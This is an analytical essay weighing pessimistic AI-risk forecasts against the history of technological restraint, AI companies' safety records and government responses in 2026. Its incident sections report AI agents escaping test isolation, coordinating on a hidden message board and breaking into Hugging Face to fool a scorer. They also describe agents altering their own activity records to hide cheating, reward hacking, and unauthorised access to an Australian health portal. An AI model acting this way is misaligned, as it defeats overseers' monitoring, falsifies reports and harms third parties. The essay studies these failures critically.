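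Grace thinks restraint often needs no treaty, because disapproval, habit and self-interest can make many people avoid the same thing. Human cloning is one example. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people. The United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. But demand for clones was small, and cloning looked dangerous for the child. One person can also defy a taboo, as a Chinese scientist did with a related technology by editing the genes of human embryos that became living babies. The scientist went to prison for it.

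Grace also complained of a double standard. In her experience, people worried about AI would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. She thinks they treat any economic pressure as unlimited and any delay short of a permanent halt as worthless. That is a fair criticism of some pessimistic arguments, though Bensinger's objection to a 20-year delay was that it would be too short for alignment research, not that it would be worthless in principle.

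Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed with many of Grace's points but objected that her ways of slowing AI were very different. They range from declining to work on AI to restricting the supply of chips. Her historical examples have the same problem, since a society that delays a vaccine trial may still be unable to stop an industry.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting only cases in which somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology but declined it because it would harm others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more plausible cases, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans, but the group had not investigated them.

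One of Heninger's cases is geoengineering by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit warming. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. Another case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times more expensive to build. Heninger also studied human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but none took place until regulators had approved several vaccines.

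These cases suggest that large benefits to society do not make a technology inevitable. Regulators can hold back a very valuable technology because they expect blame for an approval that goes wrong and little credit for one that goes well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Countries that built few nuclear power stations did not learn to build them cheaply, so the stations stayed expensive and fewer customers wanted them.

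But AI Impacts sees an important weakness in its own evidence: it is unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue geoengineering. Geoengineering would benefit the whole world, and no company could collect most of the money, whereas AI companies expect to sell what they build. The taboo on geoengineering also worked in a small research community, while AI is a mature field with many established careers. Even in that small community the taboo was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years.

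Some of this restraint was also foolish. AI Impacts thinks that public support for the current nuclear safety rules is a grave mistake, and the participant who called climate change an easy problem blamed part of its damage on the retreat from nuclear power. The same decision can therefore support both the optimistic claim that societies can stop a technology and the pessimistic claim that they judge risks badly. A p(doom) depends on both, since a government must be able to stop AI and also see the need to do so.

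### Biologists and mirror life

A more recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has created yet. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not harm it. If it escaped, it might kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of these scientists had previously hoped to create mirror organisms themselves.

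The warning about mirror organisms has had some effect. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers described the risks as "extraordinarily high". A footnote in the July 2026 U.S. policy on dangerous biological research places the creation of mirror organisms under the government's funding ban. Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore in late September. But no binding global prohibition exists, and the funding rules do not cover much privately funded work. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, Britain's main research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. The article also quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium.

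Scientists also disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be and where research should stop. At a September 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker suggested that making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might be a red line. Another thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk. The same techniques can produce useful mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary drugs, so an early red line would block more useful research than a late one.

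Scientists currently give up little by not trying to make mirror bacteria. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists raised the alarm and gave countries a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away and seemed to have few benefits, although The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* mentions the hope of using them to manufacture drugs. One researcher told Chemistry World that he supported caution but didn't expect anyone to be able to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

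Mirror bacteria may become possible sooner than expected. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made of ordinary molecules, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly speed up the creation of a mirror bacterium. Biologists gave up their own ambition to make one before any accident happened, which counts against the claim that people never act on a theoretical danger. The case will be a much better test of restraint if somebody learns how to make the organism and stands to profit from it.

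### Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium

Pessimists can accept all these successes and answer that AI is much harder. When Bensinger argued in 2022 that governments would have to do better than they ever had, he quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thinks non-proliferation succeeded partly because not every country could mine uranium, the centrifuges that enrich it remained difficult to build, and a few great powers had no interest in letting the weapons spread.

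He sees three features of AI that make it harder to control. One is that, in his view, a more powerful AI will earn its owner more money right up to the point where it kills everyone, so companies have a reason to keep increasing its power. Nuclear bombs would be comparable if they had produced "streams of gold" that grew as their owners turned up the power, then set the atmosphere on fire at some unpredictable setting.

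AI depends on software as well as hardware. Researchers keep finding ideas that let the same chips do more, and these ideas spread much more easily than centrifuges. Suppose training a dangerous system takes a cluster of 100,000 chips, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. A treaty that still allowed clusters of up to 100,000 chips would be almost useless, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

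Yudkowsky's remaining point is that an AI developer may not know which training run will produce a system it cannot control, whereas a government knows when it is launching a nuclear missile. He wrote that he would be much more cheerful if AI were all hardware, if making it more powerful brought no extra wealth, and if the catastrophic step were clearly marked. Those changes would make AI only about as hard to manage as nuclear weapons. He conceded that the narrow supply chain for advanced chips might make control more feasible.

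Grace's essay partly answers the argument that profit will push developers to build superintelligence. If a superintelligence would destroy its makers, building one is worse than useless to them, so they have no deep economic incentive to do it. They would build it only by mistake, or because they cared more about near-term success. But Yudkowsky argues that nothing marks the threshold at which AI becomes fatal, which would make that mistake likely. Grace's point is weaker if the last safe system looks much like the first fatal one, because developers would then struggle to recognise the danger before they reached it.

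The pessimists' reply also changes the basis of their forecast. Even if officials were wise and honest, AI would still be profitable, it would still be software, and the threshold of danger would still be unmarked. If handling AI demands more than any government has ever achieved, the forecast would be much the same even if the world had banned leaded petrol in 1925. The forecast then depends much less on the inadequacy premise and more on the difficulty of the problem, which includes stopping everyone from building the AI as well as aligning it.

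This position is consistent, since an institution can be adequate to one task and inadequate to another. But it limits how much a pessimist can learn from history. She can treat past failures as strong evidence for doom only if past successes, such as protecting the ozone layer, would count as strong evidence against it.

### The disasters that nobody survives to record

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. It affects any argument that relies on humanity having always come through past dangers. People can only study a history in which no disaster killed everyone, even if their ancestors were reckless and survived by luck.

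The absence of a civilization-ending nuclear war so far may be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such a war had been 1 percent a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 46 percent. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, it would be about 93 percent. Seventy-seven years without such a war therefore favour the lower risk only by a factor of two, even before allowing for survivorship bias, since no one could study this record if civilization had ended. Near misses such as Petrov's false alarm are more informative because people survive them and can record how often they happen.

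Survivorship bias is a reason to doubt that humanity would have survived whatever dangers it faced. It does not weaken the evidence from ozone, leaded petrol or Y2K in the same way, because failure in those cases would have left survivors. Plenty of people would have lived to write about a failure of the Montreal Protocol, so its success is real evidence about how governments can behave.

Another bias makes the record look worse than it is. A technology that scientists abandon early leaves few traces, so historians probably underestimate how often people show restraint. A prevented disaster can also look like a false alarm, as Y2K does to many people today. Researchers could reduce both errors by listing dangerous projects when scientists first propose them and tracking each one, including those that never get funding.

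## What does the record of AI companies show about their care?

A standard chosen after seeing what a company did can easily make the company look careless. Yudkowsky wrote his in November 2017, when an AI researcher asked him what a good AI project would need, and MIRI published it in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He complained in it that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no good project to join. He named six things a project must have and described several levels of each. The table gives the lowest level, which he called "token", and the one he considered adequate.

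| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of alignment | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may erase the AI to stop its release |
| Closure (keeping research private) | Researchers can avoid publishing, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and staff learn only what they need to know |
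| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without unusual effort, staff pass security screening, and the AI runs on computers cut off from outside networks |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vaguely that everyone should benefit | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity first and commit themselves to something like what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly |
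| Alignment mindset | Some staff are at least pretending to work on alignment | Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard, and a technical leader with a proven gift for it has almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Yudkowsky chose the levels for secrecy and security because he expected a period of at least a year in which a developer has an AGI but cannot yet align it well enough to use it to stop other projects. He thought anyone who obtained the code during that time could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. Someone who expects the first AGI to be less dangerous might consider a company safe enough without a two-year lead or a sealed server room. A company that fails this standard is therefore inadequate only if Yudkowsky's technical views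 are roughly right.

In 2017 he thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI came close. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several ways but had significantly better safety research. He guessed that "it might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind sealed off and secured part of its research, put trustworthy people in control of it, and somehow acquired the right mindset.

The mindset is the hardest part to judge from outside, because nobody can check for it without first accepting Yudkowsky's judgement of who understands alignment. He admitted that he could not give clear instructions for acquiring it that did not depend on particular people. He thought a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, though he would not rule out one led by Christiano.

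MIRI later proposed the easier test of whether a company had a written plan. Rob Bensinger wrote on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares that they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its alignment plan in 2022, even though they disagreed with the plan. A written plan puts a company's crucial assumptions in one place, where its own staff and outsiders can find the mistakes. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. A commenter found that hard to believe and thought it more likely that the companies' staff had done the thinking but had not agreed on a view or written it down.

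### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including their safety plans, testing, whistleblower protection and what they tell the public. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

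Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. All nine did worst in "existential safety", which covers their strategy and research for controlling AI that might match or exceed people. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed.

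The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Tegmark, whose p(doom) is above 90 percent, is one of its founders, and one indicator in its grading is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that outsiders can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, and nobody knows how high a grade companies would need for humanity to survive.

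Tests of the AI systems themselves avoid part of this problem. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan began publishing such tests in December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A company can evidently take great care over one danger and much less over another, and a single overall grade hides the difference.

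### Promises that companies changed

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. Unnamed people told Fortune magazine that the team had never received the promised share of computing power.

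Pessimists conclude that safety teams lose when they compete with products for resources. This case supports that conclusion fairly well, since the team's leader made the complaint himself and Altman did not deny it.

The late safety reports of 2025 are weaker evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. Pessimists argue that a company that will not finish a report on time is unlikely to accept a delay of years. But a late report does not prove that the tests were late, and none of these models was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The companies may have been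 careless about paperwork because they correctly thought it mattered little for these models.

Anthropic's change of policy matters more because it concerns capability restraint. From 2023 its safety policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

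The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. They said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

A pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Anthropic's new policy releases it from the pledge in that situation. Its leaders may still care about the danger, since in Yudkowsky's own theory well-meaning people in a bad equilibrium behave this way too. Their motives may make little difference to the forecast, because a company that continues reluctantly still builds the same AI.

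Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use of their systems. However, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. So at least one company has kept a limit that cost it money, even as it gave up others.

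### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests ran on computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own to complete a task) gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents communicated through a shared file service that they had turned into a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

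The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
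| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' heavy activity made the file service fail | The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
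| 19–21 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, found that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly |

OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It did not want the agents to attack anyone, and it had relaxed their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had received a high score for copying a program it was supposed to recreate.

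This is strong evidence of poor oversight, because staff noticed the problem three times before the attack and each time the tests continued or resumed. It also fits Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge often fails to reach decision-makers, since the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July worked for the same company.

It is weaker evidence that competition made OpenAI ignore a known danger. Unlike the DeepMind managers in the scene Yudkowsky imagined, the on-call staff may simply have misjudged something they had never seen before. But money could have contributed less directly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered most dangerous, the internal use of its best models and its main training runs, and did not monitor every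 run in which a model could use tools. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, so a company in a hurry has a reason to leave some runs unmonitored.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It was survivable partly because the agents were clumsy. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, they gained nothing because the company was using a different version of the scorer. Yudkowsky and Soares would say a superintelligence would not make such a mistake. But the failures in the table did not depend on the agents' intelligence, and a company can correct them before it has to contain anything much smarter.

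### Other break-ins and the Australian delay

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the earliest of them in April. These disclosures make it less likely that the problem was unique to OpenAI. They also came from companies examining their own records and publishing what they found.

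OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about an intrusion. In June, one of its agents researching public spending on health gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said his government heard nothing until 10 September. OpenAI replied that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", and that it had found no evidence that they opened patient records.

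Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that the government gave to parliament. These indicate that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the victim until four weeks later, when it wrote to a public email address. Before that, OpenAI apparently didn't know for up to two months what its agent had done, a monitoring failure like the one before the Hugging Face attack. Pessimists have reason to find the delay in reporting more worrying, because better software would not have prevented it.

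OpenAI may have been slow because it had many organisations to notify. By late October it had told more than 100 about unauthorised activity by its agents. That might explain a delay of a few days, but it is a weaker explanation for taking four weeks to tell a national government. The documents also revealed a nine-day delay on the Australian side, and Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had not detected the intrusion. The government had missed a break-in on its own website for three months, so it would struggle to supervise the company responsible.

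By contrast, when OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed that role publicly a day later. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had less to gain from staying silent.

### Opening the records to outsiders

In its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and said a committee of its board would oversee the review. It published the 37-page report five weeks later. It also asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, to examine what the agents had done.

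Three researchers did most of this work over six days at OpenAI's offices. One was Greenblatt, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, so OpenAI did not choose only people likely to reassure the public. The researchers received about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's account, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the researchers' conclusions, except where they said so. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR as saying it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

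OpenAI let critics read its internal records within weeks of the accident, which is rare in other industries. The investigators published findings that were embarrassing for the company, including that agents had altered the records of their own actions to hide cheating from the scorer. METR said that OpenAI's openness "sets an excellent precedent".

However, the investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and staff had dismissed the main warnings in May and June. The public account of how managers responded to those warnings, which is the part most relevant to whether the company was careful, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. In The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue,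 asks for a law requiring companies to publish both what their engineers requested and what the agents did. At present each company decides how much to reveal.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped using its best models on its research computers for any work in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to sell, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a serious violation is false.

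On 20 September, soon after the changes, an internal model trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog got around a filter to consult a chatbot on the internet. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, causing confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. The response was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company, but it was still far slower than OpenAI intended.

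OpenAI had another lapse, as Yudkowsky's law of continued failure would have predicted, but the law would not have predicted the company's reaction. In June, staff had let a test continue after tracing suspicious activity to the agents' message board. In September, the company halted training of its most capable models for 11 days because an agent had asked an outside chatbot for help.

During the pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses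 that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Exame notes that OpenAI's research computers still have the outside connections they need to operate. Yudkowsky's 2017 standard required complete disconnection for AGI code, so OpenAI's security did not meet it even after the overhaul. OpenAI considers the new protections sufficient to resume training but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

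In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* listed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the company's new models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the extra weeks may have helped. But reward hacking is a different fault from exceeding authorised limits, and 25 test scenarios cannot show that OpenAI has fixed either. Zvi also mentioned the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside it. If they can examine decisions as well as models, they could provide what was missing from the investigation of the July attack.

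### What incidents can prove

News reports are a biased sample of what companies do, because tests that stay contained don't make the news. Suppose a company runs 1,000 risky tests a year and each has a 99.9 percent chance of staying contained. The chance that at least one escapes is 63 percent, so one escape reveals little about how careful the company usually is. But the same calculation supports the pessimists if a single escape could be fatal, since even 99.9 percent would then be far too low. OpenAI has notified 100 or more organisations, which suggests that its failures in 2026 were more common than in this example.

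Openness also biases the record, because much of what the public knows about OpenAI's failures comes from documents that OpenAI published or handed to investigators. A company with a failing grade may report no incidents because its models are too weak to break out, because its tests are safer, or because nobody there is looking. Counting incidents would reward companies that don't look, and if readers punish companies for honest disclosures, companies will disclose less. Grades that give credit for openness, like those of the Future of Life Institute, partly correct for this, but they can also be too high for a company that describes its failures well and repeats them.

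Stopping after an accident shows that a company can react, but someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everyone needs evidence that companies will stop before one. Two cases provide some evidence of this. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in most major software, before releasing a version with more safeguards in June 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra was also shelved before it caused any public harm.

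The slowdown of the original Astra is a less clear case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires extra protection during development at that level. The company followed this rule, which it had written in advance, by slowing its work on Astra and pausing internal activity that did not comply. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack had happened only weeks earlier, and a related model had used what the agents left behind in OpenAI's own network. Nobody can tell whether the company would have been as strict without the attack. Its policy also lets its leaders overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards. This would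 be acceptable under Yudkowsky's first dimension only if those leaders understood the danger themselves.

These delays were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and it began releasing Astra less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Kokotajlo and Bensinger both think alignment would take far longer. The companies have shown they will accept a delay of weeks when they can see a specific fault and expect to fix it. No company has yet faced a fault it could not fix within a few weeks while a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's revised policy is the best available evidence of what a company would do in that situation, and it supports the pessimists' view.

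The least careful capable company may matter more for p(doom) than the average one, since better monitoring at OpenAI would not make up for recklessness at xAI. How much the failing grades matter therefore depends on how far the companies that received them are behind the leaders. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. If the ability to build a dangerous AI spreads as quickly as Yudkowsky expects, the companies now ranked lowest will probably have it before anyone has time to solve alignment. If the leaders stay well ahead, their conduct will matter most. OpenAI's monitoring improved quickly in the second half of 2026, though from a very poor start.

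## How have governments and rival companies responded to AI risk so far?

If companies stop only for weeks at a time, a longer halt has to come from governments or from an agreement among rivals. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect neither in a 2017 essay on fire alarms. Citing the experiment with students in a smoky room, he argued that an alarm assures each person that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. People may need that assurance even if they have already smelled the smoke. He thought AGI would have no such alarm. Experts would keep disagreeing until very near the end, and people would never be able to treat AGI as imminent without fear of embarrassment.

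He predicted both what people would say and what they would do. They began to speak up sooner than the essay suggests. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England that November and signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm.

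Binding rules took longer to adopt and were easier to remove. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

MIRI's 2024 newsletter, which expressed relative hope for international agreements, is the clearest sign that near-certain pessimists revised their view. Other worried observers have been more open about their surprise. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, wrote that the American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. By October, in *AI #189*, Zvi described a "preference cascade" among AI insiders, in which people who had hidden an opinion voiced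 it once they saw others do so. Bensinger had complained in 2023 that worried researchers kept quiet for fear of sounding strange. If that fear held them back, a few public resignations could, much like a fire alarm, make it easier for others to speak up.

### Appeals from inside the industry

In July 2026 about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the idea, Kokotajlo said in an interview that Lawfare, a website about law and national security, recorded on 3 August. He found this "really encouraging", because until recently the companies' declared plan had been to go as fast as possible.

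Less alarmed specialists also took the proposal seriously. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. If pacing became necessary, they would want governments to define in advance when automated research becomes too risky. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Because they were not certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm from badly designed rules, they mostly recommend preparations, such as developing technology that lets countries check an agreement without trusting each other.

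Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September when he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion column hostile to the president, Amodei promised independent auditors the same permanent access to Anthropic's systems as its employees have. Altman agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

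Amodei had proposed three steps: these embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman pledged to match that commitment. Evaluators can make a company more honest, but they barely slow it down. The other two steps would slow companies down, and no company can take them by itself. Rivals that privately agreed to slow down might also break competition law, so they have good reason to want a government involved.

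AI companies kept releasing new models. By 19 November, according to Zvi, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had two new models, and Google had two more, called Hydrogen and Neon. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time that day, which gave it many new owners who stand to gain from growth. A pessimist can say that executives were asking for a rule they did not expect to get. But people caught in a bad equilibrium would also ask for a common limit while refusing to stop alone. If Congress drafted a law that would really slow the leading companies, the executives' response would help show which explanation is right, because insincere executives would lobby against it.

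### Washington says no and intervenes anyway

Trump answered Amodei the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. Common Dreams reported that he said "Whoever wins AI wins" and that the dangers would never happen. A day later he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. CBS News later quoted Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

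The government's response has been close to what a pessimist would have predicted. The people building AI had warned officials about the risk, and the president treated the warning as a conspiracy that helped China.

Although the speeches suggested there would be no supervision, his administration had already intervened. In May, *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (Zvi, 2026) described the Commerce Department deciding who could use Mythos while the intelligence agencies fought it for control of the decision. Zvi thought events were dragging the government "kicking and screaming" into supervising new models. The government was worried about cyberattacks, which officials already understood, and it can restrict access to a model that is good at hacking without believing that AI might escape human control.

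On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Days later he put Jay Clayton, an experienced regulator, in charge of a new AI taskforce. Zvi called the choice "a great relief", given who else might have got the job.

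Local politicians asked harder questions, though they had less power. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath on 5 October. Council members pressed them on whether they could quantify the risk of catastrophe, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, criticised the industry's reliance on voluntary safeguards. Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, ignored its subpoena. Google's representative supported a comprehensive federal framework, which only Congress can provide.

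The November elections made such a law more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators to join it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

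Public opinion would support AI safety laws. Wiblin cites polling in which 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, and almost 80 percent of Republicans would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. Yet he expects a strong bill to be vetoed, or to avoid a veto only after Congress has weakened it so much that it does little good. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports, and a requirement that companies secure their models against theft by foreign governments before training more powerful ones. That last rule could halt a company's training, though for national security reasons.

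### Which measures bind

| Measure | Does it bind? | Who enforces it | Does it restrain capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Nobody | No; outsiders learn more |
| White House accord | No | Nobody, though Trump promised an overseer | No; it adds internal controls and audits |
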